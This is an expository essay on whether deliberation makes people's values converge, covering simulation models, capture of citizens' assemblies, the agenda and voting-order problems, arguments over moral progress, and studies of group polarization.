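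Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of sentences and arguments, with two random starting points for each. He counted only end points that had the best possible score and a perfect match between theory and judgments. Of the 13,621 starts that reached at least one such end point, 10,440 each led to a single end point every time, while the others could end in different places depending on how the computer broke ties. In 2,444 pairs, both starts had a single end point, and the two starts shared the same one in 648 of those pairs (27 per cent).

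The result is more hopeful on a looser measure, which counts a pair as compatible if one person could hold both sets of judgments without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end. But Freivogel notes that a pair counts as incompatible if either member contradicts herself, as many random starts do. Some of the increase therefore comes from reasoners removing their own contradictions, not from the two moving closer together. On a finer measure of similarity, pairs usually ended slightly more alike than they began, and those that started closest also finished closest.

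Freivogel also tried every possible starting point for 30 of these sets of arguments. In the median set, 870 starting points led to only 22 different qualifying fixed points. So reflection eliminated most positions. Yet in all 30 sets, every sentence in the pool was accepted at some end point and rejected at another.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a different model, in which ten reasoners consider cases one at a time. Each begins with a rule, and when an intuition about a case conflicts with it, she can change the rule, make it stricter or looser, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case. When the ten started from diverse rules, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. They converged more when they all started with the same rule, but they could still diverge, because one might revise her rule where another ignored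 her intuition. Having more intuitions increased this divergence because it gave them more of these choices to make.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter got the ten agents to agree fairly reliably only by also giving them the same order of cases, the same habits for handling conflicts and the same ranking of how much each feature of a case matters. They consider this combination very unlikely in real life.

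The reasoners in both models cannot talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that talking would help a great deal. It probably would within one group, but it may not help two separate groups. In DeGroot's model, conversation can produce complete agreement inside each group while leaving one at 0.575 and the other at 0.425.

### Can people see their own changes coming?

Probability theory supplies a test that can expose some bad deliberation while it is going on. Suppose someone thinks a reform has a 60 per cent chance of working, and she is about to read the results of a trial. Good results would raise her estimate to 80 per cent and bad results would lower it to 40. Her beliefs are consistent only if she thinks that good and bad results are equally likely, because

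0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

A rational reasoner's estimate now must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expects that average to be 70 per cent, she should be at 70 per cent already. She can still sometimes predict the direction of her next change of belief, although people often say she can't. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that her keys are in the kitchen will probably be surer after she looks, but the small chance of a large fall balances the likely small rise.

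Members of the group with the stubborn third person fail the test. After one round, the first two are at 0.5 and could calculate that they are heading for 0.63, but they take several more rounds to get there because they keep treating the same opinions as new information. Members of a polarizing group would also fail if they could predict from the initial majority which way they would move.

A group can pass the test and still drift indefinitely, because in pure drift every step is random and nobody can predict the next one. A group that moves steadily from 20 toward 0 does fail if its members know where they are heading. The test also assumes that people already see everything their beliefs imply, but much of deliberation is working that out.

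The test is also hard to apply to values, because it concerns the probability that something is true. A woman may know that having a child will make her care much more about playgrounds, and she isn't irrational for not caring yet. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no errors and regularly turns altruists into egoists. If egoism could be true and the novel gives good reasons for it, an altruist who learns of the novel's effect should move toward egoism before reading it. If the novel only changes what readers want, she has a good reason not to read it, but she can't use the test to find out which kind of novel it is.

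She could instead estimate what she would value after a particular idealization procedure. The test applies to that estimate because it is a factual prediction, but the estimate doesn't help her choose the procedure.

### What could pull from every starting point

The best reply in defence of convergence is that some considerations attract people wherever they begin. If all six people in the two groups of three also gave a weight of 5 per cent in every round to a consideration that points to 0.7, and shrank their other weights to make room, the gap between the groups after n rounds would be 0.15 × 0.95ⁿ. It would still be 0.13 after three rounds, but would fall to about 0.05 after 20 and below 0.001 after 100, by which time both groups would be very close to 0.7. As in the toy equation, even a weak pull eventually removes the effect of the starting point if it is the same for everyone, though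 a weekend would be too short to notice this.

Severe pain is a plausible source of such a pull. People who have felt it tend to think it is bad, whatever philosophy they were brought up with. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the view that the goodness or badness of an experience is part of the experience itself, so that having it inclines a person to judge it correctly. Alternatively, the arguments for the correct moral view might be much stronger than the arguments for any other. Either kind of pull should work on aliens and AI systems as well as on people. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think that convergence only among humans is less likely than convergence among a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AI systems, and also less likely than convergence among hardly any beings.

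That conclusion again depends on how much agreement they require. Shared human nature may be too weak to make everyone choose the same ideal experience but strong enough to make everyone condemn torture. Even pleasure and pain don't influence choices consistently, since people also seek out sad films and exhausting exercise.

The reply has to work separately for each free parameter. The awfulness of pain can lead everyone to agree that torture is bad without settling how many mild headaches would be worse than an hour of it. Carlsmith himself expects that hardly any of the people he might become through reflection would devote themselves to eating bricks, so even incomplete convergence would rule out many sets of values. Someone who wants reflection to select a single set would still need a way to choose among those that remain. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade and compromise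 between people who still disagree.

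## The case that deliberation is steered by those who control it

Whoever runs the discussion could also be the source of a pull that affects every group, wherever it starts. People who expect capture think this danger is built in, because somebody has to organise any deliberation, and those who care most about the result have the most reason to want to help organise it.

Even a well-meaning organiser can steer the outcome. An official who thinks nuclear power is a mistake may leave it off a list of energy options, and the participants may never notice the omission.

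### Before anyone votes

Someone has to decide whether to hold a deliberation. Elstub and Khoban point out in *Citizens’ assemblies* that parliaments and governments commission many of these assemblies and often control their design. A government can call an assembly only when it expects to like the answer. The assemblies as a whole could then favour the government even if each one were fair.

The next point of control is membership. A lottery decides who is invited, but not who accepts. Suppose a town is evenly split over a new tram line, and 5 per cent of supporters accept but only 3 per cent of opponents do. The overall rate is 4 per cent, the median that Spada and Peixoto found, and supporters get 62.5 per cent of the seats. Organisers can correct for age, sex and education, but this restores the balance of opinion only if opinion closely follows those traits. The political scientists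 Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, add that a substitute with the same recorded traits as a refuser may still be bolder, or keener on fame.

Interested groups can also try to influence people before the lottery selects them. Landa and Pevnick expect that if lotteries replaced elections, energy companies would keep trying to shape public views of climate change, because anyone might be selected and get a vote.

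The organisers of an assembly choose its question. If a government asks an assembly how to cut emissions, the members cannot easily decide to discuss housing instead. Elstub and Khoban report the objection that such an assembly shows what people think about the organisers' topic but not which topics they consider most important.

Giving the members more power doesn't remove this problem. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has proposed replacing elected parliaments with 20 legislatures, each with 450 members chosen by lot and each responsible for one area, such as health or trade. *Lottocracy*, Greene's (2026) review of Guerrero's book, describes further assemblies that would coordinate them. But someone would have to decide whether a carbon tax belongs to energy, transport or taxation, and how much money each area can spend. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political theorist Bagg thinks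 that these may be the most important questions of all, and that facilitators would settle them out of sight. Political parties also fight over the agenda, but partly in public.

Elstub and Khoban cite research suggesting that information influences participants' opinions more than anything else in the process. Experts can have this effect without lying. Professional regulators who depend on an industry for their facts often end up favouring that industry, and Bagg sees no reason to expect people new to a subject to resist any better. Training the members for longer would teach them more, but it would also give the trainers more time to influence them.

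The chair, or the facilitator in a small group, decides who speaks and when to move on. Even if the chair gives everyone equal time, some people will have more influence than others. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that some people are better at expressing their views in terms others consider reasonable, and that listeners take some speakers more seriously whatever they say. Both advantages tend to go to people who already have status.

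The philosopher Iris Marion Young objected to the norm of calm argument. Elstub and Khoban explain her view that marginalized people's arguments and ways of speaking are likely to strike others as unreasonable, especially when they threaten a more advantaged group. If a tenant shouts about the mould in her child's bedroom while a landlord quietly presents a spreadsheet, and the facilitator asks everyone to stay calm, only the tenant has to change how she speaks. Young wanted deliberation to allow other ways of giving reasons, such as telling stories, though people aren't equally good at those either.

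This is capture only in a loose sense, because it can happen without anyone choosing the norm for its effect. But it could do as much damage, because a norm that helps the same sort of people every time pushes all the groups in one direction. If chance decided who was loudest in each group, the errors would tend to cancel out over many groups. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, includes "domination" among the distortions that critics attribute to small-group discussion.

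### How the order of votes can decide the result

Suppose 99 people must decide whether to expand a small airport (A), keep it as it is (B) or close it (C). They fall into three equal blocs.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 members | A, expand | B, keep | C, close |
| 33 members | B, keep | C, close | A, expand |
| 33 members | C, close | A, expand | B, keep |

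The last bloc thinks keeping a half-empty airport is worse than either expanding or closing it. Each bloc's ranking is coherent, but the majority's preferences are circular. Expanding beats keeping by 66 votes to 33, keeping beats closing by 66 to 33, and closing beats expanding by 66 to 33. This is called a majority cycle, which Condorcet also discovered.

Now let the chair put two options to the vote and match the winner against the remaining one.

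| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand or keep | Expand | Expand or close | Close |
| Keep or close | Keep | Keep or expand | Expand |
| Close or expand | Close | Close or keep | Keep |

The chair only has to hold her favourite back until the second vote, which she can do without lying or miscounting ballots.

Members who foresee the outcome can vote tactically. Under the first order, the bloc that most dislikes closure can vote to keep the airport in the first round, because keeping it would then beat closing it. If everyone looks ahead like this, the three orders lead to keeping, closing and expanding, respectively. A chair who knows whether her members vote honestly or tactically can therefore still get any result she wants by choosing the order.

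Deliberation may make such cycles rarer. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) argues that discussion can do this even if people still prefer different options, as long as they come to agree on what the disagreement is about. Suppose the third bloc comes to see the choice as being about how much airport to have. Its members still want closure, but they now prefer a small airport to a big one, so they rank the options C, B, A. Nobody's first choice has changed, but keeping the airport now beats each alternative by 66 to 33, whatever the order of votes.

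The group's preferences have become single-peaked. This means that the options can be placed along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. In that case the favourite of the middle voter wins every pairwise vote (if the number of voters is odd). Large groups rarely fit one line perfectly, so List and colleagues measure how close they come:

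S = m/n

Here n is the number of people and m is the largest number of them whose rankings all fit a single line. In the airport example, S rose to 1 from 66/99, the lowest possible score for three options without ties.

List and colleagues compared S before and after discussion on 13 issues in nine deliberative polls, with these results:

| Issues or participants | Average change in S |
|---|---|
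| All 13 issues | +0.101 |
| 10 issues with low or moderate public attention | +0.134 |
| 3 issues with high public attention | −0.006 |
| Participants who knew more afterwards (10 issues) | +0.147 |
| Participants who knew less afterwards (10 issues) | +0.052 |

The largest rise in S, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. Half the participants discussed the tax first and half discussed the local airport first. In each half, S on the tax question rose largely or entirely around the time they discussed it, which is good evidence that the discussion caused the rise. Agreement on the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues.

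So discussion does seem to organise people's disagreements, at least on questions they haven't already argued about for years. But on all 13 issues in these polls, both before and after discussion, some option could at least tie with every rival in a pairwise vote. List and colleagues therefore didn't observe deliberation breaking a cycle that would have left a group without a winner. They infer that deliberation protects against cycles because S rose, and simulations show that cycles are less likely when S is high.

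The effect may also depend on how willing people are to listen. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) found in computer simulations that deliberation among people strongly biased toward their own opinions tends to create incoherent group preferences.

Single-peaked preferences also don't prevent the chair from changing the outcome by removing an option. In the airport example, even after the third bloc has changed its ranking, closure beats expansion by 66 to 33 if the chair strikes "keep" from the list. The members would have chosen keeping the airport over closing it by the same margin.

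### After the vote

Whoever receives the recommendations can adopt the ones they like and ignore the rest. Elstub and Khoban describe how authorities may also choose recommendations that match their existing plans. Suppose an assembly makes 50 recommendations and the government carries out 30 that were already in its programme. The assembly's success rate would be 60 per cent even though it had changed nothing. The OECD's figures on how many recommendations governments carried out don't separate such cases from real influence.

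An advance promise to act on an assembly's recommendations helps, although its terms matter. The mayor of Gdańsk has committed to carry out any recommendation that more than 80 per cent of an assembly supports. That is a stronger commitment than most assemblies get, but it does not bind the mayor if a fifth of the members vote no.

### Why clean results may not carry over

Landa and Pevnick accept that lobbyists don't generally target deliberative polls, though one might expect them to if capture is so easy. They also accept that interest groups left alone the citizens' assembly that considered electoral reform in British Columbia. They explain both cases by the stakes, since deliberative polls have no authority and the assembly dealt with an unusual subject on which nobody could easily tell in advance who would win or lose.

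Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Say a favourable rule is worth £100 million a year to a company. An advisory assembly has a 10 per cent chance of changing the government's mind, and the rule would last two years. Winning over the assembly is then worth

0.1 × £100 million × 2 = £20 million

If an assembly's decision is binding and lasts 20 years, winning it over is worth £2,000 million. A company that would have to spend £50 million to win over an assembly will ignore an advisory one and go after a binding one. If none of 150 deliberative polls had ever been captured, statisticians could be fairly confident that the rate of capture was below about 2 per cent, but only for bodies as little worth capturing as a deliberative poll.

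A trade association can reward members of a powerful assembly without anything that looks like a bribe. If it becomes known for giving former members well-paid jobs, current members can work out how to get one. Elected politicians face the same temptation, but those who want another term have to keep their voters reasonably happy. Members chosen by lot lack that constraint because they leave office however they behave. Some would refuse such jobs out of civic duty, but Landa and Pevnick doubt that a system should rely on this, since no single member's honesty is enough to keep the others honest. Their book *Representative Democracy* (2025) defends elected representatives against lottery-based systems more generally.

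Changing how long members serve doesn't solve the problem. Members who serve briefly depend on officials who know far more than they do and can delay an unwelcome decision until the next members arrive. Those who serve for years learn enough to challenge the officials, but they also have time to get to know the lobbyists. Optimists about deliberation need long runs for better arguments to overcome the starting point, but outsiders also have the most to gain from capturing a long run on an important question.

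Landa and Pevnick's argument is theoretical, as they acknowledge, because no country is governed by people chosen by lottery. It also gives more reason to expect attempts at capture than to expect those attempts to succeed. A powerful assembly would also attract journalists and rival lobbyists, who might hinder one another.

### What each defence protects

Athens and some medieval Italian republics filled offices by lot, partly to stop any faction from giving them to its friends. Bagg argues that selection by lot still protects against capture in several ways. Powerful people can't choose who serves, they have less hold over members who have no political career to protect, and the members don't share the blind spots of a political class. Outsiders can still try bribes or threats, but these are easier to police than hints about a future job. However, a lottery also rules out choosing people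 for good reasons.

The other common defences also protect particular points of control.

| Defence | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by lot | Who receives an invitation | Who accepts it |
| Short terms | Members' independence from lobbyists | Their dependence on staff and experts |
| Balanced advisers | The information | Who picks the advisers |
| Private ballots | Each member's vote | The options and the order of votes |
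| Public records | The chair's conduct and the use of the result | The decision to convene |

Balance on an advisory board is hard to achieve, because giving every organised interest a seat still leaves out people who aren't organised. Elstub and Khoban consider such boards essential but not sufficient.

Private ballots and public records can also conflict. In *Citizens’ assemblies*, Welp reports the argument that a secret ballot shields members from public pressure and lobbying. It also makes votes harder to buy, because the buyer can't check how a member voted. But other citizens can't check either. A sensible compromise is to publish the briefing papers, the order of votes and the totals, but not how each person voted.

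None of these defences controls who writes the question. Bagg would give randomly chosen citizens a much narrower job. They would sit on an oversight jury for a few days or weeks and decide whether officials had favoured a private interest over a defined public one, for instance in awarding a defence contract. Service would be compulsory, which deals with the problem of who accepts an invitation. The jury would take most of its agenda from outside accusations and most of its information from openly opposed advocates, so it would depend less on supposedly neutral staff.

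This protects more points of control than anything in the table, and trial juries already handle serious cases in much the same way. But the method works for juries because lawmakers have settled the standard beforehand and left them a yes-or-no question. People deliberating about what to value have no such standard, and anyone who wrote one for them would already have decided much of the answer.

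## How improvement can be told from mere change

Without an agreed standard, asking someone whether deliberation improved her values reveals little, because she will nearly always say that it did. If she thought her old view was better, she would go back to it, so she will tend to approve of whatever view she ends up with. This applies both to people who have just joined a cult and to people who have just left one.

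Random drift in a whole society's values can also look like progress. Suppose those values follow a pure random walk, with a typical step of one unit per decade. They would typically have been 5 units from today's values 25 decades ago and 10 units away 100 decades ago. A historian who judges the past by present values will therefore see a long approach to the truth, with setbacks along the way. Someone from a thousand years ago, judging the same changes by their own values, would see an equally long decline.

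In 1845 the theologian John Henry Newman proposed tests for telling a true development of church doctrine from a corruption.

### What each yardstick can measure

Gains in knowledge are the easiest improvement to check, because marking a factual question doesn't require a theory of ethics. In the Australian deliberative poll on becoming a republic, many more participants could say afterwards how a prime minister would remove the president.

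People can also reach better moral conclusions by learning more, without changing their values. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern quotes C.S. Lewis's argument that England stopped executing witches because people stopped believing in them. Anyone who still thought her neighbours were killing people with powers from the devil would probably want them punished. Lewis considered the change a great advance in knowledge but not a moral advance, just as a man isn't humane for putting away his mousetraps because he thinks the mice have gone.

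But a quiz can't show whether people learned the right facts. If an assembly on sentencing hears ten facts about the cost of prisons and none about the victims of crime, its members could get full marks and still have heard only one side.

Greater consistency is also fairly easy to measure, but people can achieve it by giving up sound judgments. Someone with nine sound judgments and one prejudice can become consistent by revising the nine to fit the prejudice. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, notes that the demand to treat like cases alike has helped movements for equality but can also narrow people's concern, and that plenty of societies have moved in that direction.

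Asking participants again a year later can catch changes that came from a passing mood or a persuasive neighbour. Regret is more informative than approval, though. Suppose 95 per cent of people who changed for the better would still endorse the change after a year, and so would 85 per cent of people who changed for the worse. If good and bad changes are equally common, an endorsement raises the chance that a change was good from 50 per cent to only 53, while a regret lowers it to 25. (These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two groups of endorsers probably is small.)

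Agreement among independent runs is good evidence against drift, but not against a bias that all the groups share. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* applies this to history, arguing that moral views can converge for reasons unrelated to rational debate. Anyone who takes convergence as a sign of truth therefore also has to show that it happened for the right reasons.

The strictest test of improvement is agreement with answers that outside evidence has settled, but questions of value have no such answers. A method with a good record on facts might still earn some trust on values, if both draw on the same abilities. Some philosophers, called rationalist intuitionists, think that whatever allows people to know mathematical truths without experiment also allows them to know some moral truths. Even if they are right, a good record in mathematics wouldn't fully carry over to moral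 questions, where people more often have money, pride or a way of life at stake.

### The argument from moral progress

Michael Huemer, who holds this view, thinks history supplies the missing evidence. He argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that societies have become more liberal over the centuries because liberalism is true. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook on which people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect, and gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong.

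His evidence comes from several areas. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, but about half were by the time he wrote. Women could vote almost nowhere before about 1920. Aristotle thought people could justly acquire slaves through a kind of hunting, and slavery is now illegal in every country. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3.

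Huemer thinks the shift toward liberal values can't be a random walk. The changes all fit one coherent outlook, continued in the same direction for centuries, and reached nearly every country. If slavery ended because industry made it unprofitable, separate causes would have had to make women's suffrage popular and turn people against torture at the same time, which would be quite a coincidence. Liberal beliefs also go against the biases one would expect from evolution and upbringing, such as favouring one's own tribe.

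Huemer thinks the simplest explanation is that people slowly discovered the truth, as they did in science. The ancient Egyptians thought the earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, and the Iroquois thought a muskrat had made the land by piling mud on a turtle. Astronomers in Egypt and Japan now agree that the earth formed from a cloud around the young sun.

Huemer accepts that people can't justify their culture's morals with beliefs they got from that culture. He relies instead on the pattern of moral changes, which a historian could describe without approving of any of them.

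The economist Robin Hanson thinks a steady trend over centuries doesn't fit rational learning. In *Testing Moral Progress*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that rational people shouldn't be able to foresee their own changes of belief, whereas people could have foreseen a steady trend. Huemer could answer that societies aren't ideal reasoners and that slave owners had good reasons to learn slowly. That seems true, but it also makes the trend look less like the product of careful reflection.

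### Other ways to get the same trend

Liberal values may have spread in one big wave that could easily have carried other values. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War.

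The coincidence that impresses Huemer is also less striking if the changes helped to cause one another, as Hopster argues they did. Campaigns for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's language of rights, the American Revolution set an example for the French one, and India's independence movement inspired many others. Countries endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights after negotiating at the United Nations, rather than arriving at it independently. If 30 pupils hand in the same answer because 29 of them copied it from the other, the teacher has only one piece of evidence that it is right.

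A second explanation is economic. Hanson reports that national values differ along two main dimensions, one of which closely follows average wealth. A country that suddenly gets richer also jumps up this scale. The causation may run both ways. In an analysis of 49 nations described in *Cultures and Persons*, growth in wealth and growth in "emancipative" values, which put individual freedom above obedience to the group, each predicted the other.

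Slavery is an awkward case for Huemer. If moral discovery ended it, abolition should have followed the discovery. But Hopster cites historical research finding that people disputed the morality of slavery well before the abolitionist movement gained strength, and argues that the movement succeeded only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative.

Cofnas (2019) adds a simpler motive in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*. Most people in an oppressive society dislike being oppressed and demand better treatment when they get the chance. People also find it easier to feel for strangers as life becomes safer, and neither process requires anyone to perceive a moral truth.

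Pressure to conform could also produce convergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890, while the church was under this pressure, its president reported a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many countries gave up slavery under British pressure, and most dictatorships now at least pretend to be democracies.

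These explanations account for the spread of liberal values without appealing to moral truth, but they don't show that those values are wrong. Wealth or foreign pressure could push people toward the truth by luck, and Cofnas concludes that convergence by itself supports neither side. The explanations also predict different futures. For instance, if liberal values spread because they suit industrial economies, we have little reason to expect them to keep spreading once human labour has lost its economic value.

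Even if the progress was real, deliberation may have caused only part of it. Enslaved people, women and colonised peoples won better treatment through persuasion, but also through protests, strikes and sometimes wars. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that chickens can't do any of these things. So past gains for people who could fight back are weaker evidence of what deliberation will do for beings who can't, or for people who don't exist yet.

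### The circle that also narrowed

Huemer writes that it is hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. Gwern thinks this is partly because people forget what they have stopped caring about. Ancient societies gave great weight to gods, sacred places and ancestors, and modern ones have dropped nearly all of them. The usual account, in which the circle of moral concern expanded from family to nation to humanity and then to animals, leaves out these losses.

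The dead have fared especially badly. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, largely so that people would pray for his soul for ever, and he provided ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers for its chapel. He now receives two prayers a year, according to Richard Dawkins, whom Gwern quotes.

Some of these examples are weaker than they look, for the reason Lewis gave about witches. People who stop sacrificing to Apollo because they no longer believe in him haven't become less considerate. The dead are a harder case because nobody doubts that Wykeham existed, but people may have changed their minds about whether he can still benefit.

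Prisoners and farm animals are better examples because nobody disputes that they exist. Gwern cites a Justice Department estimate of 216,000 victims of sexual abuse in American detention in 2008, and doubts that mass imprisonment is much better than the floggings it replaced. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that factory farming didn't exist in 1900 and that by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year. They also note that someone who thinks more happy lives make the world better could regard the move to smaller families as an enormous loss, since the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman.

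Liberals can reply that most of these changes aren't changes in what people value. Chickens suffer more than they did in 1900 because people like cheap chicken, and hardly anyone thinks the chickens deserve it. But this reply would also rule out some of Huemer's evidence, which includes changes in practice such as falling murder rates.

### Are national values coming together?

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries the same questions since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used its data up to 2022 on 406,185 people in the 76 countries surveyed in more than one round. They put the answers to 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them within each country, and calculated the standard deviation of the country averages in each round. A rising standard deviation means the countries' average answers are moving apart.

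It rose on 27 of the 40 questions. The largest increases were on questions about personal freedom, including 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and 61 per cent on euthanasia. Some of their examples show how this happened:

| Question | Western country | Other country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience important in a child | Australia, 39% to 18% | Pakistan, 32% to 49% | 7 to 31 points |
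| Divorce justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia, 0.45 to 0.74 | Pakistan, 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Homosexuality justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada, 0.49 to 0.74 | Hong Kong, 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |

The Canadian and Hong Kong figures run from about 2000 to 2020. Over that period, income per person in both places rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000, so wealth alone doesn't explain the direction in which values change.

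The average divergence was small, with a typical country's distance from the world median growing by about 0.003 per round on the 0-to-1 scale across all the questions. Among 33 countries with data for all three decades, values moved further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries became more alike.

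This counts against the claim that the world is already converging on liberal values, but it does not refute Huemer. In two of the three rows above, both countries moved in the liberal direction, but one moved faster. Suppose two countries start at 0.2 and are both heading for 1, but one covers half the remaining distance each decade and the other a tenth. The gap between them grows to 0.48 after three decades, then shrinks to about 0.1 after twenty decades. We therefore can't tell from forty years of surveys whether a country is moving slowly toward the same values or heading toward different ones. Pakistan's move toward obedience is harder to explain this way, as is the flat average for Asia and Africa on these questions.

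Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna compared nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. According to LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026), more educated people were significantly closer to American values in 70 per cent of those countries, while income showed no such link. Muthukrishna's explanation is that school systems still reflect their Western origins, in which case students may simply be absorbing what their schools teach. An optimist might say instead that education helps people to think and that thinking leads to liberal values.

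The psychologist Thomas Talhelm argues that modernization can widen differences because wealth lets people act on the values they already have. In *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, his worldwide evidence also comes from the World Values Survey, but he adds Chinese census data on divorce, living alone and living with relatives. Rice-growing areas were only slightly more collectivist than wheat-growing areas in 1990, but the difference had grown and become statistically significant by 2020, even as people left farming. The census data measure how people live, which may be an imperfect guide to what they value.

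All of these studies record opinions people already hold. Most respondents have never spent even a weekend deliberating about euthanasia, so the surveys can't show what they would think after extended reflection.

### What can be shown about values

Researchers can show that people know more and contradict themselves less after deliberating, and can check whether those people still hold the same views a year later. These checks are enough to identify some mistakes, but not to show that the remaining values are better, particularly when two groups have corrected their mistakes and still disagree.

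If groups with different organisers, sources and initial majorities deliberated independently and reached the same conclusion, their agreement could add considerable evidence of improvement, even without known correct answers to moral questions. The history of nations doesn't provide this evidence, because countries copied and coerced one another and still disagree on many questions.

The abolition of slavery probably has the strongest claim to be an improvement. Slavery's defenders relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and many contradicted their own talk of equality. Enslaved people also objected to slavery before it was abolished, so the case for abolition never depended only on the approval of people raised with the new values. Greater tolerance of euthanasia and a preference for smaller families may be improvements too, but showing that would take much more than their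 present popularity.

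## Whether discussion moves people by argument or by group pressure

Researchers can't check answers to most questions of value against known correct ones, but they can still study how people came to change their minds. Someone who changed her mind because she heard a good reason has better grounds for her new view than someone who changed it to fit in. The two are hard to tell apart because both may end up agreeing with the majority.

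### Why like-minded groups go further

In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 Coloradans in ten groups, most with six members. Half the groups came from liberal Boulder and half from conservative Colorado Springs, and the researchers screened out people who didn't fit their city's reputation. Everyone privately rated three proposals on a ten-point scale: an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples. After about fifteen minutes of discussion, in which each group tried to reach a joint decision, the members privately rated the proposals again.

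Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie report in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) that the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Average support for the climate treaty fell from about 5 to about 3 in Colorado Springs and rose slightly in Boulder, where it had started above 9. Discussion pushed the two cities further apart, while members of the same group mostly ended up closer together.

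Sunstein offers two explanations for group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme in their views after discussion. The first is that like-minded people have a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose each of six members who favour a treaty knows three arguments for it and one against, and no two members know the same ones. Each will hear fifteen new arguments for the treaty and only five against it. Even an open-minded member could reasonably come away more confident.

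The other explanation is that people change their views by comparing themselves with others, even if they hear no arguments. A woman who thinks she supports the treaty more than most people do finds that everyone else in the room supports it just as much, so she moves a little further in favor to stay ahead of them.

A group that polarizes may be responding to a biased sample of reasons rather than to social pressure. Supplying the missing arguments can correct that bias, whereas social comparison is best prevented by keeping people's positions private. Deliberative polls try to do both, as Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* They use balanced briefing papers and private questionnaires, and their moderators don't allow shows of hands. If Sunstein's explanations are right, groups in these polls should polarize much less.

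### Three measures in 21 deliberative polls

Luskin and colleagues checked this in 21 polls. Eleven took place in the United States, five in Britain, two across the European Union, and one each in China, Australia and Bulgaria. The polls had 5,736 participants in 372 small groups and covered 139 issues. Each group gave opinions on several issues, which made 2,601 group-issue pairs.

For each pair, Luskin and colleagues put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, and calculated:

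homogenization = spread before − spread after

polarization = (average after − average before) × S

domination = (average after − average before) × R

Spread is the standard deviation of the members' opinions. S is +1 if the group's average began above 0.5 and −1 if it began below, so polarization is positive when the group moves further toward its original side. R is +1 if the socially advantaged members began above the group's average and −1 if they began below it. Luskin and colleagues defined the advantaged in four ways: men, people with more education than the poll's median participant, people with higher incomes, and people with all three advantages.

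If a group of four has opinions that start at 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 and end at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the spread falls from 0.22 to 0.11, so homogenization is 0.11. The average rises from 0.70 to 0.75, so polarization is 0.05. If the two members who started highest are the best educated, domination by education is also 0.05.

If people mostly change their minds to fit in, or because confident members talk over the rest, all three measures should usually be positive and fairly large. In fact they were tiny:

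| Measure | Share of pairs above zero | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | +0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to +0.008 |

The average reduction in spread was less than 0.015, an amount that two people in a group of 20 can produce by each moving a tenth of the scale toward the average. Yet the typical participant moved by about 0.2, or a fifth of the whole scale. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved toward each other, and for each advantage considered separately, the advantaged members moved slightly further.

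The spread of views within groups hardly fell, which is probably the most informative of these results. If every group simply followed its most confident speaker, polarization and domination would each occur about half the time without anyone weighing an argument, provided such speakers were equally likely to be on either side of an issue and equally likely to be rich or poor. But members' views would also move toward the speaker's, and the spread would fall sharply.

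Luskin and colleagues go further and take the results as a sign that participants were weighing the merits. They reason that good arguments should undo outside influences on people's opinions. Partisan news pushes opinions toward the extremes, while ignorance and inattention keep them near the middle. If these influences are about equally strong, deliberation should polarize groups about as often as it moderates them. But they could also have easily explained a moderate lean either way by supposing that one influence was somewhat stronger. The results are much better evidence against strong group pressure than for good reasoning. Nobody has observed the judgments that participants would supposedly reach after full consideration, and Luskin and colleagues only assume that everyone has one.

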